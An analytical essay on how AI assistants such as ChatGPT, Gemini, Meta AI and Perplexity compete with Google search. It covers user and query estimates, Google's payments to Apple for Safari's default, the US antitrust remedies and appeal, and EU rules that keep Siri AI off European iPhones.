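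ChatGPT's growth seems to have affected searches on the iPhone too. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services, told a court in May 2025 that searches in Safari had fallen the month before, for the first time in 22 years. He attributed the drop to people using ChatGPT and Perplexity (Rogelberg, 2025, *Searches on Safari dipped for the first time in 22 years*). Google replied that its total queries from Apple devices were still growing. Both claims could be true if people had moved from Safari to Google's own app. Cue also had a reason to stress the competition, because Apple's income from Google depended on the case.

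### How much of ChatGPT's use is search?

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a study by company economists and Harvard's David Deming, used software to sort 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. It classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing (such as drafting a text) and 11% as expressing (such as personal reflection). In a separate breakdown by topic, the share of messages classed as seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in the year to mid-2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*.

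This kind of use still appears common. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking was still the largest category outside work, and that seeking information was one of the three leading topics.

Neither category matches search exactly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or clarification, which would include asking ChatGPT to explain its own last answer. The narrower topic leaves out practical guidance, such as how to unblock a sink, which people often look up on Google. So probably between 24% and 49% of messages could have been searches. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, which puts the number of possible searches at 600 million to 1.2 billion a day, or 4–9% of Google's volume.

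Other estimates from 2025 are much lower. The Decoder's *ChatGPT search hits a billion weekly queries* reports OpenAI's count of web searches, a billion a week or about 143 million a day. Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro estimated 66 million "search-like" prompts a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Google is still 210x bigger than ChatGPT in search*. That is about a ninth of the lowest figure derived from OpenAI's study.

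The definition matters just as much for OpenAI's claim in November 2026 that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many searches as Google. OpenAI counts a search each time a question makes ChatGPT look something up on the web, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes the interview where OpenAI made the claim. But ChatGPT's software determines when that happens. MediaPost reports data from the marketing company Semrush in which the share of ChatGPT sessions with web search enabled ranged from 15% to 66.3%. OpenAI could therefore increase its search count several times over without users asking more questions.

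These numbers also help check the earlier estimate for Siri AI, which assumed that people who keep using it ask two general questions a day. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users each sent an average of 3.6 messages a day, about 0.9 of them to seek information. At that rate, the Siri AI estimate falls from 90 million questions a day to about 40 million. In late 2026, ChatGPT's weekly users average about 2.3 searches a day if OpenAI's claim is right, but only about 0.9 if seoClarity's estimate of 7.5% of Google's volume is right. Two a day is therefore a fairly optimistic assumption for an assistant that people are only beginning to trust.

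### Gemini grew after it got better

Google launched its chatbot in March 2023 as a website called Bard. It later renamed it Gemini and made it the built-in assistant on many Android phones. The two companies have announced these numbers of users:

| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 200 million | – |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 700 million | 650 million |
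| Early 2026 | 900 million | 750 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion | More than 1 billion |

Darth Sahara (2026), citing The Information, reports in *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users seven months earlier. ChatGPT then apparently gained another 200 million users in two months. OpenAI described the new total as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", so it may include people who use OpenAI's other products but not ChatGPT.

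The two columns can't be compared directly. If 100 people use an assistant every week and another 100 use it on one random day each month, it has 200 monthly users but only about 123 in a typical week. Gemini would therefore have fewer than a billion users if Google counted weekly users, as OpenAI does.

Being built into Android can't explain the timing of Gemini's growth. Google said Gemini queries tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025, although most people still had the same phones. Visits to Gemini's website doubled between August and November, while visits to ChatGPT's grew by about 1%, according to Sensor Tower data in EMARKETER's *Apple leans on Google’s Gemini for next-gen Siri overhaul*. A preset assistant on a phone gives people little reason to visit a website, so this growth probably came from something else.

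The most likely cause is that Gemini got better. Google released a very popular image generator in August 2025 and its Gemini 3 model in November. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* describes "significantly higher engagement per user" after the release of Gemini 3. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was worried enough to declare a "code red" in December and told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT.

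Android may still have increased the effect of these improvements, because many people who heard about the image generator already had Gemini on their phones. Anthropic's Claude, which had no such built-in distribution, offers a rough comparison. Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, a gain of 148 million. Gemini gained about 350 million in roughly the same period, according to a calculation from Google's figures in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Only part of the difference can be due to Android, because Google is also much better known than Anthropic and the two counts use different methods.

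### AI answers inside Google Search

Google's search page gives it an even better way to reach people than Android does. AI Overviews appear without anyone asking, so Google could show AI answers to people who already used its search engine, much as Apple put its own maps behind an icon iPhone owners already tapped.

People have to choose AI Mode, but they can do so without leaving Google. It had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches. Many are probably questions that people might otherwise have asked a chatbot.

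*Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as becoming one product. This will make it harder to tell who wanted an AI answer, because people who make the same search may either read the AI Overview or scroll past it.

AI answers don't seem to have driven people or advertisers away from Google. Google credits AI with its fastest growth in queries in five years. Its search revenue rose by 17% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Pichai, and by 12% in the third, according to Xinhua.

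ChatGPT may have grown without reducing the use of Google. Graphite estimates that combined use of search engines and chatbots for search rose 26% worldwide between 2024 and 2025, that search engine use didn't decline, and that ChatGPT now accounts for 20% of search-related traffic. If search engine use had stayed flat, the increase would make up 26/126, or 21%, of the new total, so almost all of ChatGPT's share could be additional searching. Many people may still have moved some questions from Google to ChatGPT while asking more overall, so it's unclear how many queries Google lost.

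### Meeting Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. The News in Data compared how long it and the other two assistants took to reach a billion users:

| Assistant | Launch | Where people find it | Months to a billion | Who counts as a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | September 2023 | Inside Meta's apps | 20 | Anyone who uses it in a month |
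| Gemini | March 2023 | Android, Google's apps, a website | About 41 | Anyone who uses it in a month |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | A website and an app | About 44 | Anyone who uses it in a week |

Meta AI was the fastest by far, but its total includes people who came across the assistant while using an app for something else. In WhatsApp, for instance, people can reach it through the message search bar. Someone who tries it there once has shown much less interest than someone who downloads ChatGPT. Meta hasn't given a new total since May 2025.

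Meta's newer assistant, Muse, gives a better idea of how many people will choose an AI product from the company, because they have to set up an account to use it. Muse launched in August 2026, and *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. This is a good start for a new product, but it is less than 3% of the two countries' population of more than 380 million. Meta's apps have 3.64 billion daily users worldwide.

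Comparing Meta AI with Muse doesn't isolate the effect of building an assistant into an existing app, because Muse is an agent, which carries out tasks for people, and had been available for less than three months. But a billion people using an assistant inside WhatsApp doesn't mean that as many would seek it out.

Some user counts are even looser. EMARKETER forecast 90.9 million American Siri users in 2026 and said that Apple's deal with Google would add them to Gemini's reach. These people may never open Gemini or know that Google contributed to Siri's answers. If they switched from ChatGPT to Siri, Apple would gain their queries and Google would receive a licence fee.

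### Counting users the same way

Independent estimates avoid some of these problems. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, two-thirds more than Gemini's 662 million. Google's own figure for Gemini was 900 million. The two Gemini figures may differ because Sensor Tower misses some people who use Gemini through a phone's assistant button, or because Google defines a user more broadly.

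The number of questions people ask is closer to what matters for search. Rijo reports Comscore's estimates of how many prompts Americans sent to seven assistants:

| Assistant | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini | 17% | 30% |
| The other five together | 13% | 20% |

A 20-point fall in five months is remarkable, though Comscore didn't publish its panel size or margin of error. The fall also doesn't necessarily mean that people used ChatGPT less. If total prompts grew by 40%, ChatGPT received as many in June as in January. That growth is plausible, because Graphite estimates that US AI use quadrupled between December 2024 and December 2025.

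ChatGPT has lost market share to both Gemini and other assistants. Fortune (2026), citing the app research firm Apptopia, reports that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Gemini's gain was less than half of ChatGPT's loss, and the rest went to other apps, including Grok. If Android were the main reason for ChatGPT's decline, Gemini would probably have gained more.

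People who use Gemini also seem to be using it more often. Its daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, while its monthly users roughly doubled, from 450 million to 950 million. If a preset button had mainly brought in people who tried Gemini once and forgot about it, monthly users would have grown faster than daily users.

### Renting a place on someone else's phone

ChatGPT has been built into Siri since December 2024. When Siri couldn't answer a question well, it could offer to send the question to ChatGPT. People had to turn this feature on, and at first it worked only on the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 16 and other recent Apple devices. ChatGPT received only the questions Siri passed on, unless someone asked for it by name.

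ChatGPT's placement in Siri can't explain most of its growth. ChatGPT already had 200 million weekly users in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). By May 2025, its adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries, where few people own a new iPhone, as in the richest. OpenAI also opened web search to all logged-in free users in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024), so a sharp rise in ChatGPT searches that winter would be hard to attribute to either Siri or the new feature.

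Perplexity had more to gain from being on other companies' phones because far fewer people knew its name. It had about 10 million monthly users in 2024. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said it handled 780 million queries in May 2025, or about 25 million a day, less than 0.2% of Google's volume.

Perplexity has made deals with mobile networks and phone makers. Networks such as SoftBank in Japan and Airtel in India gave their customers a free year of its paid service. Motorola began preloading the app on new phones in 2025. Samsung went further in February 2026, announcing that people could open Perplexity on its new Galaxy phones by saying "Hey Plex" or holding the side button.

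Perplexity's deals with Airtel and Samsung gave it different advantages. Airtel's offer could reach about 360 million customers, but it only lowered the price, and the search bar on their phones still used Google. Samsung gave Perplexity its own access point, which should matter more for people who don't already want to use it. But Samsung's phones also come with Gemini, so Perplexity has to compete with another assistant on the same device.

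Total user numbers would be a poor way to judge any of these deals, because free subscriptions and preloading overlapped in time and people who already used Perplexity could also take a free year. Judging the Samsung deal would require knowing how many owners of the new phones were still asking Perplexity questions after a few months, compared with owners of similar phones that didn't have it preloaded. For the network deals, the best test is how many people kept using Perplexity after the free year ended.

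Apple also discussed working with Perplexity, but Cue testified that Perplexity would probably not become Safari's default. A small company can therefore pay for placement on many phones and still not get the default position, which most searches go through.

### Why OpenAI and Perplexity want more control

Perplexity and OpenAI have both tried to gain more control over how people reach their assistants by releasing browsers. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Atlas in October. A company with its own browser can send questions from the address bar to its own service and let its assistant read the open page or fill in a form there. The owner of an operating system has both of these powers on a larger scale, along with others.

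On a phone, however, a browser is still an app on another company's operating system. People have to install it and make it the default, and it can't take over the assistant button. Perplexity therefore needed phone makers even for its browser, Comet. Srinivas told Reuters in July 2025 that Perplexity was talking to them about preinstalling it, but that convincing them to replace Chrome wasn't easy.

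OpenAI is also developing a device. In May 2025 it agreed to buy io, a hardware company founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. With its own device, OpenAI would no longer need Apple's or Google's permission to listen for a wake word or use what is on the screen. People trust OpenAI's assistant more than Apple's, but OpenAI would start with no installed base, while Apple has billions of devices.

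OpenAI and Perplexity may have built browsers for other reasons, such as collecting data or giving subscribers something more to pay for. Those reasons don't explain OpenAI's device as well, because ChatGPT already runs on almost any phone. OpenAI probably thinks depending on Apple and Google will become riskier as assistants do more than answer questions, because an assistant needs the operating system's permission to work inside other apps.

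Apple is now making more use of this control. *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search* (Siegler, 2026) describes Apple's plan to let Siri AI carry out tasks in other companies' apps, starting with a developer preview. Siegler sees this as Apple's answer to ChatGPT and Muse, which could otherwise make apps unnecessary.

### Distribution, quality or habit?

Siegler argues that ChatGPT succeeded mainly by breaking people's habit of using Google, and that money was never the main obstacle. Microsoft spent billions of dollars on search without getting nearly as far. A broken habit would explain ChatGPT's growth, but not why Google's queries are growing at their fastest rate in five years. ChatGPT seems to have created a new habit alongside the old one.

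The new habit doesn't tie people strongly to one assistant. Siegler reports using ChatGPT, Claude and Muse for searches, and ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell quickly once others improved. This is encouraging for Apple, since people who use several assistants may be willing to add Siri, but they can also drop it more easily if it disappoints.

Comparing ChatGPT with Gemini and Meta AI can't separate distribution from everything else:

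- ChatGPT launched first and had to teach people what a chatbot was. Meta AI started ten months later, when hundreds of millions of people had already heard of them, so it should have needed less time to reach a billion.
- All three have free versions, but what people get for nothing keeps changing. In October 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to its Flash-Lite model.
- People trust the brands to different degrees. Many already associated Google with answers to questions and WhatsApp with messages from friends.

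Changes within one assistant are more informative, because the brand stays the same. Gemini was already on Android when its use took off in 2025, so being there wasn't enough by itself to drive that growth. Microsoft's experience with Copilot on Windows suggests the same. But this doesn't show how Gemini would have done without Android. One could estimate that by comparing Gemini's share of AI prompts on Android phones with its share on iPhones, where people have to download it, and adjusting for the possibility that Android owners already like Google more.

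Gemini is the best recent example of a platform owner catching up quickly. Comscore put its share of American prompts at 17% in January 2026, 34 months after launch, and at 30% five months later. A similar result for Siri AI by 2029 would be very good for Apple. But Google had its own leading models, the largest web index and a search page that billions of people already used, so Gemini's success is weak evidence of how far Apple could get with licensed technology and a better assistant button.

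## Do payments and competition law keep device makers out of search?

Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Safari. Apple does very little to earn this money, and launching its own search engine would put it at risk. A US court found in 2024 that the payments had discouraged Apple from competing with Google. The court has since restricted the contracts but still allows the payments. Competition law also limits what Apple can do with its own devices, especially in the EU, where iPhone owners can't use Siri AI.

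### When selling access beats competing

A device maker can sell its search default to another company or keep it for a search engine of its own. Keeping it pays only if:

own search profit > revenue share lost + cost of entry

In 2023, an economist testifying for Google accidentally revealed that Apple received 36% of the advertising revenue from Safari searches. At that rate, a $20 billion payment means Google earned about $56 billion from those searches.

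Suppose that Apple replaced Google with its own search engine and kept 80% of the searches. Assume that running the engine cost $11 billion a year, which was Google's estimate for a half-size version, and that selling advertisements cost another $5 billion, which is a guess. The result would depend on how much Apple could earn from each search.

| Apple's earnings per search, compared with Google's | 100% | 80% | 50% |
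|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising income | $44.4 billion | $35.6 billion | $22.2 billion |
| Own search profit, after the cost of selling advertisements | $39.4 billion | $30.6 billion | $17.2 billion |
| Revenue share lost | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost of entry, per year | $11 billion | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Gain or loss from competing | +$8.4 billion | −$0.4 billion | −$13.8 billion |

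Apple would have to earn about 81% as much per search as Google to break even, not counting the cost of setting up the engine. A newcomer would probably start much nearer the right-hand column. Apple reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 internal assessment that came out in the Google case. It expected to lose more than $12 billion in revenue over the first five years after leaving Google, even if it kept 80% of the searches.

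If Google couldn't pay Apple at all, Apple would lose the $20 billion whether or not it competed. Competing would then bring in $6.2 billion a year even in the right-hand column. The payments can therefore make an otherwise profitable search engine unprofitable for Apple. Apple would still have to compare running its own engine with selling the default to another company, such as Microsoft, but Microsoft would have less reason to pay well if Google weren't bidding.

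Siri AI is a different case because it doesn't change Safari's default search engine. Apple loses money only when people ask Siri something they would otherwise have searched for in Safari. At about 8 billion Safari queries a week, the $20 billion payment comes to roughly 5 cents per query. If 90 million typical queries a day moved from Safari to Siri AI, Apple would lose about $1.6 billion a year. That is several times the cost of computing the answers, at the prices assumed earlier, but only 8% of the payment.

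The loss would be much smaller if Siri AI mostly answered questions that carry no advertisements, since Google has no revenue to share from those. Apple therefore has some reason to leave a search for a new vacuum cleaner in Safari, even if it lets Siri explain a solar eclipse.

### Apple, Google and Bing

Apple first licensed Google's search engine for Safari in 2002, and no money changed hands. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), in 2005 Google began paying Apple a share of its revenue to be the only default, because it was worried that Yahoo might replace it. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to choose other defaults while still receiving money from Google, and Google refused both times.

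Microsoft tried repeatedly to make Bing the default search engine in Safari. It once offered Apple all of the advertising revenue from Safari searches, according to Google's *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026). Apple still expected to earn less than it did from Google. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that there was "no price that Microsoft could ever offer" to make the switch worthwhile.

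Apple can earn less from 100% of Bing's Safari search revenue than from 36% of Google's. Suppose Google earns $100 from a batch of Safari searches and gives Apple $36. If Bing were the default, kept 60% of the searches and earned half as much from each, its total revenue would be $30. Even if Microsoft gave Apple all of it, Apple would be $6 worse off. Apple called Bing "horrible at monetizing advertising", and found in a 2021 study that Google was better than Bing at every access point.

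Apple used Bing for Siri's web results from 2013 to 2017, then switched to Google. In 2018 Microsoft proposed selling Bing to Apple or running it with Apple as a joint venture, according to a court filing by Google. Buying Bing would have given Apple a complete web index and an advertising business, but Apple declined. Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified that Apple made more money from Bing's existence than Microsoft did, because Apple could threaten to switch to Bing when it bargained with Google.

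Google treats this history as proof that it won the default fairly. But Apple was comparing Bing with a Google that already had the data and revenue from Safari's searches. The choice was also all-or-nothing, because Google wouldn't let Apple send a few searches to Bing and still be paid for the rest.

### Did the money keep Apple out?

In 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google's payments had "unquestionably" contributed to "keeping Apple on the sidelines of search", as quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's brief. The court thought that Apple had built the capacity to launch a search engine and that the revenue share gave it a reason not to. The loss of Apple as a potential competitor is a separate harm from the harm to existing rivals such as Bing or DuckDuckGo.

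Cue gave the court a different explanation in December 2024. Apple wanted to take part in the hearings on remedies, and in a written declaration Cue listed three reasons why it had no plans for a search engine:

- It would cost billions of dollars, take many years, and divert money and staff from other work.
- AI was changing search so quickly that such a large investment would be risky.
- Apple would need to build a business selling targeted advertising, which wasn't one of its main activities and would have to fit its promises about privacy.

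Cue also rejected the idea that a ban on payments would push Apple into search. He said Apple would have to either offer Google in Safari without being paid or remove a search engine its customers wanted.

All three reasons are believable, and the cost estimates from the trial support the first. But Apple was trying to protect $20 billion a year, so it had a strong reason not to tell the court that it would build a search engine once the payments stopped. It has since become more willing to sell advertising and now sells ads in Maps. By building Siri AI, it has also paid for much of what a search service needs, though not for the results page or the advertising system, which would compete most directly for Google's revenue.

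In the May 2025 testimony about the first fall in Safari searches, Cue also predicted that services such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude would eventually replace ordinary search engines. He said Apple was looking at adding them to Safari as options, but they weren't ready to be the default, partly because their web indexes needed to improve. Google quotes him in its brief as saying that Apple had to choose "what's best for our customers, and today, that is still Google".

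Cue admitted he had lost sleep over the possible loss of Google's payments. If people keep moving their questions from Safari to chatbots, the payments will shrink even if every court allows them. Apple would then lose less revenue by competing with Google in search. A fall in Safari searches could therefore gradually weaken Apple's incentive to stay out of search, as a ban on payments would do immediately, although one month of decline is weak evidence that this has begun.

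### What the court changed

Judge Amit Mehta decided the main remedies on 2 September 2025 and entered the final judgment on 5 December. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, to order choice screens, or to ban payments for defaults. Google may still pay Apple, but the contracts now have to be very different.

| Measure | What Google has to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusive terms | Stop making payment for one access point depend on getting another | In force since 3 February |
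| One-year limit | Let every default agreement end after a year | In force since 3 February |
| AI products | Follow the same rules for Gemini and Google Assistant | In force since 3 February |
| Index data | Give competitors a single snapshot of some data from its web index | Waiting for detailed terms |
| User data | Share records of what people search for and click | Waiting for detailed terms |
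| Syndication | Supply competitors with search results and text advertisements for five years | Waiting for detailed terms |

Google wanted to keep multi-year contracts that partners could leave annually. In its December opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia instead required each agreement to end after one year, because Google's partners had tended to renew without seriously considering anyone else. Competitors now know when each default will be available and can prepare an offer. The contract that Apple and Google renewed in 2021 runs through 2026, and any replacement can last only a year.

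The ban on exclusive terms is more useful to Apple. Google can't make its payment for Safari conditional on also being the default in Siri, Spotlight or Safari's private browsing mode. The rule applies to each device separately, and the court gives the example of two iPhones of the same model. Apple could therefore send the searches from one in every hundred iPhones to its own service and still collect Google's money for the other ninety-nine, whereas in 2012 it would have had to risk the whole payment.

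A trial on 1% of Safari searches would cost Apple about $200 million a year in lost revenue share, which is trivial for a company of its size. It would also show how many people go back to Google and how much each search earns, the two numbers that matter most in the earlier table. But Apple would still need a search engine good enough to test, and before a full launch it would still have to decide whether to give up about $20 billion a year.

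Mehta extended the rules to AI because Google might otherwise promote Gemini with the same methods it had used for its search engine. He refused Google's request for looser terms, which would have let it require phone makers to take Gemini if they wanted Google Maps. The rules cover AI products if answering questions on a wide variety of topics is one of their main functions, so they don't apply to the AI features in Google Photos or Gmail.

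They presumably don't cover the Gemini models that Apple licenses for Siri AI either, since pressing the side button opens Apple's assistant, not Google's. If so, Apple has to renegotiate Safari's default every year while it depends on Google for AI under a multiyear contract. Google could be generous or difficult in one negotiation because of the other, even if neither contract mentions the other.

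### Could Apple use Google's data?

The measures on data and syndication are meant for a "Qualified Competitor". To become one, a company has to protect users' data, pose no risk to US national security, and show that it plans to invest in competing in search or with search. The US government and the states decide who qualifies, with advice from a committee of technical experts. Companies have to qualify again every year, to prevent them from taking the data and then abandoning their plans to compete.

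These measures could help a new search service where it is weakest. The index snapshot would include pages it hadn't found. Click records would help it learn which pages satisfy people, the information Apple most lacks. When its own index had no good results for an obscure search, such as a small town's bus timetable, it could show Google's.

In its first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries, and this limit falls over the next four years. The search start-up Neeva, which could answer about 60% of queries itself, would only just have stayed within the first-year limit. A company that starts with a smaller index than Neeva's would also need results from another source. The five-year supply is meant to give competitors time to improve, but a company that improves slowly will lose access to Google's results before it can do without them.

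Google will also have to supply text advertisements for five years. These ads could matter more to Apple than the search results, because Cue named the lack of an advertising business as a reason to stay out of search. Apple could start with Google's advertisers and decide later whether to build its own sales team.

It isn't clear that Apple would qualify. It has told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that it doesn't intend to build a search engine, and it presents Siri AI as an assistant, not a competitor to ChatGPT. Apple could argue that Siri AI competes "with" search engines without being one, and the court chose the word "with" so that AI companies could benefit. But Apple would have to say openly that it intends to take searches from Google, while Google pays it for searches and supplies the technology behind its assistant. OpenAI doesn't have this problem, and the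 court named it, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would easily qualify again.

MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that nobody had received any data by May 2026, because the committee hadn't settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the rules on who qualifies. Google had asked Mehta to suspend these duties during the appeal. Mehta denied the request as premature because so little had been decided, but left Google free to ask again.

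In October, Google was still disputing the details, complaining that the government and the states wanted measures that went beyond the court's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). A long delay would use up much of the three years in which Siri AI could quickly become a search contender, though the data would still have some use because the judgment lasts until early 2032.

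### The appeal

Google appealed in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and a group of states also appealed on 3 February, the day the judgment took effect. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole judgment. The government and the states want the court to keep the ruling against Google and reconsider the ban on payments.

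Google's main argument is that it made the best offer. It says Apple and Mozilla decided for themselves that a browser should have one default, and both preferred Google's search engine. Google also denies that its contracts were exclusive, since Apple sold bookmarks in Safari to Bing and Yahoo and let users change the default. It argues that a contract breaks the law only if it stops a competitor from winning with a better product or price, and that the court never found that Apple would have picked anyone else. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes a later filing in which Google says that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws."

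Google makes two further arguments, either of which could undo much of the judgment. First, it says Mehta defined the market too narrowly by leaving out sites such as Amazon and Expedia, where people also look for things to buy, and that it would have no monopoly if the market included them. Second, it says Mehta couldn't order it to share data without first working out how much of its success came from the contracts rather than from having a better search engine. It objects especially to helping AI companies, which didn't exist as competitors at the time and have done very well without its data.

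The U.S. Department of Justice answers that a company with a better product still has no right to lock its competitors out. About half of American queries went through defaults covered by Google's contracts, which left rival search engines with too little data and revenue to improve. The department relies heavily on the 2001 *Microsoft* decision, in which the same appeals court condemned Microsoft's restrictions on the best ways to distribute rival browsers, even though people could still download Netscape Navigator. It also compares Google's payments to Apple with deals in which a drug company pays the maker of a cheaper copy to stay off the market. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such deals can be illegal even if both companies profit.

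The comparison with drug companies is imperfect because a drug maker that pays for delay usually gets nothing else, while Google got billions of searches from Apple. But a payment can buy both searches and less competition. The table above suggests that $20 billion was enough to make competing unattractive to Apple, even if Google wanted only the searches.

The dispute over the payments is about when a judge may consider a remedy's effects on others. Mehta accepted that a ban could encourage new competitors, but feared that it would hurt phone makers and browser companies, and cripple some of them. The department argues that a court must first find a remedy that restores competition, and can consider the effect on others only when choosing among several effective remedies. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that, without a ban,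 Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

Several outside groups agree with the government. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) complains that Mehta left in place the system of paying for defaults that he had condemned in 2024. Mehta did promise to reconsider a ban if the other measures fail to restore competition.

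The fear of crippling harm is much more convincing for Mozilla than for Apple. Mozilla gets most of its revenue from Google. Apple could lose $20 billion a year, about 15% of its free cash flow, and remain one of the most profitable companies in the world. A ban on payments to only the largest device makers would avoid much of the harm that worried Mehta and still remove Apple's main reason for staying out of search. Mehta didn't consider a partial ban in detail because the government had offered too little evidence for one.

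In the autumn of 2026 the two sides jointly asked the appeals court to give the case priority and hear it as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In its final brief, filed on 21 October, the government still described the argument as not yet scheduled. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027, and the losing side could then ask the Supreme Court to review it.

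If Google wins its appeal outright, it could again insist on all of Apple's access points or none, and its competitors would lose their claim to its data. If the government wins its own appeal, the question of payments would probably go back to Mehta, so Google's payments wouldn't stop at once. For now, Apple is in a more comfortable position than ever, because it can take Google's money and try alternatives without giving up much while it waits for the appeals.

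### The EU and the missing Siri AI

In the United States, the judgment restricts Google but leaves Apple free to give its own assistant the best places on the iPhone. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts Apple directly. It sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large companies that control important routes between businesses and customers, and the European Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking those rules.

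The most important rule for an assistant is the interoperability rule, which requires Apple to give competing services free access to any operating system feature its own services can use. For Siri AI, these features could include the side button, the contents of the screen, and the index of a person's messages and emails. Apple may take measures to protect the device's security only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate.

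The Commission applied the Act to the iPhone's operating system in 2023 and to the iPad's in 2024, but hasn't applied it to the Mac or the Vision Pro headset. Siri AI is missing from exactly the two devices that the Act covers, which is good evidence that the Act is the reason, rather than translation or a shortage of servers.

Apple has objected to the rule since June 2024, when it withheld its first set of AI features from the EU. It said the rule could force it to weaken the security of its products and put people's private data at risk. The argument is stronger for Siri AI, which can read far more personal information than those features could. A person might trust Apple with years of messages but not want every chatbot company to be able to ask for them. In September 2025, Apple called for the EU to repeal the Act.

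The Commission says that the Act doesn't prevent anyone from releasing a product in Europe, and that Apple makes that decision itself. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, treated Apple's 2024 announcement as an open admission that the features would have harmed competition. The Commission also points out that the Act allows security measures and that a rival assistant would still need a user's permission to read anything.

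Sharing the index of someone's messages is riskier than sharing a button, and a careless permission could expose people who never agreed to it, such as the senders. But that risk doesn't explain why Apple can't release a version of Siri AI that answers questions from the web without using personal data. Such a version would need only the access points, which Apple could share without giving away anyone's emails, though it may not want to.

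Earlier disputes suggest that Siri AI's absence from Europe may not last. Apple brought its first AI features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about half a year after the American release, and live translation for AirPods arrived after about three months. Its tool for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, announced in 2024, was unavailable there for much longer. Siri AI resembles that tool in how much of the phone it can access.

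If Apple does release it, people will probably be able to give ChatGPT some of the same powers. The Commission's July 2026 decision on Android is a good guide to what it might ask of Apple. Apple has already gone part of the way in Japan, where a new law took effect in December 2025 and iPhone owners can now set the side button to open a different voice assistant.

Siri AI would keep the advantage of being the default even under such rules, because most people wouldn't change the button, as the experiments with search engines suggest. But Apple could no longer offer something ChatGPT can't, and would have to win over its heaviest users through the quality of its answers alone. Apple currently has neither advantage on European iPhones, because the old Siri gives nobody a reason to leave ChatGPT.

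### Two American cases against Apple

The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024, separately from its case against Google. It accuses Apple of protecting a smartphone monopoly by making it harder for people to leave the iPhone. Its main examples are messaging, smartwatches, digital wallets, streamed games and "super apps" that combine many services. A judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, and the trial has not started, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

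Apple keeps some of the iPhone's functions for its own products, and the department wants the court to stop it from using this control against technologies that would work on any phone. None of the complaint's examples is an AI assistant, but an assistant that handles people's shopping, messages and travel on both iPhones and Android phones would fit that description well. If Apple lost, a court could order it to open the functions that competing assistants need, which would bring the American rules closer to the European ones.

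A break-up of Apple looks much less likely. Law360 counts three attempts by American authorities to break up large technology companies, all unsuccessful. Any order would also come late. The case against Google took almost five years from the first complaint to the remedies. At that pace, Apple would face an order in early 2029, a few months before Siri AI's three years end, and it could then appeal.

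xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025, together with the social network X. It complains that ChatGPT was the only chatbot built into the iPhone, which gave OpenAI a supply of questions that xAI's own chatbot, Grok, couldn't get. It argues that these questions help a company improve its product, much as click data helps a search engine. It also accuses Apple of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store. Apple answered that its agreement with OpenAI wasn't exclusive and that it had always planned to work with other AI companies. A judge let the case go ahead later that year.

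Apple's deal with Google has since made Apple's defence easier, because OpenAI is no longer its only AI partner. But the deal doesn't settle xAI's complaint, because Google supplies technology for Siri without appearing in it under its own name. xAI also has to show that being left out of Siri really harmed it, which may be difficult because being in Siri contributed little to ChatGPT's growth.

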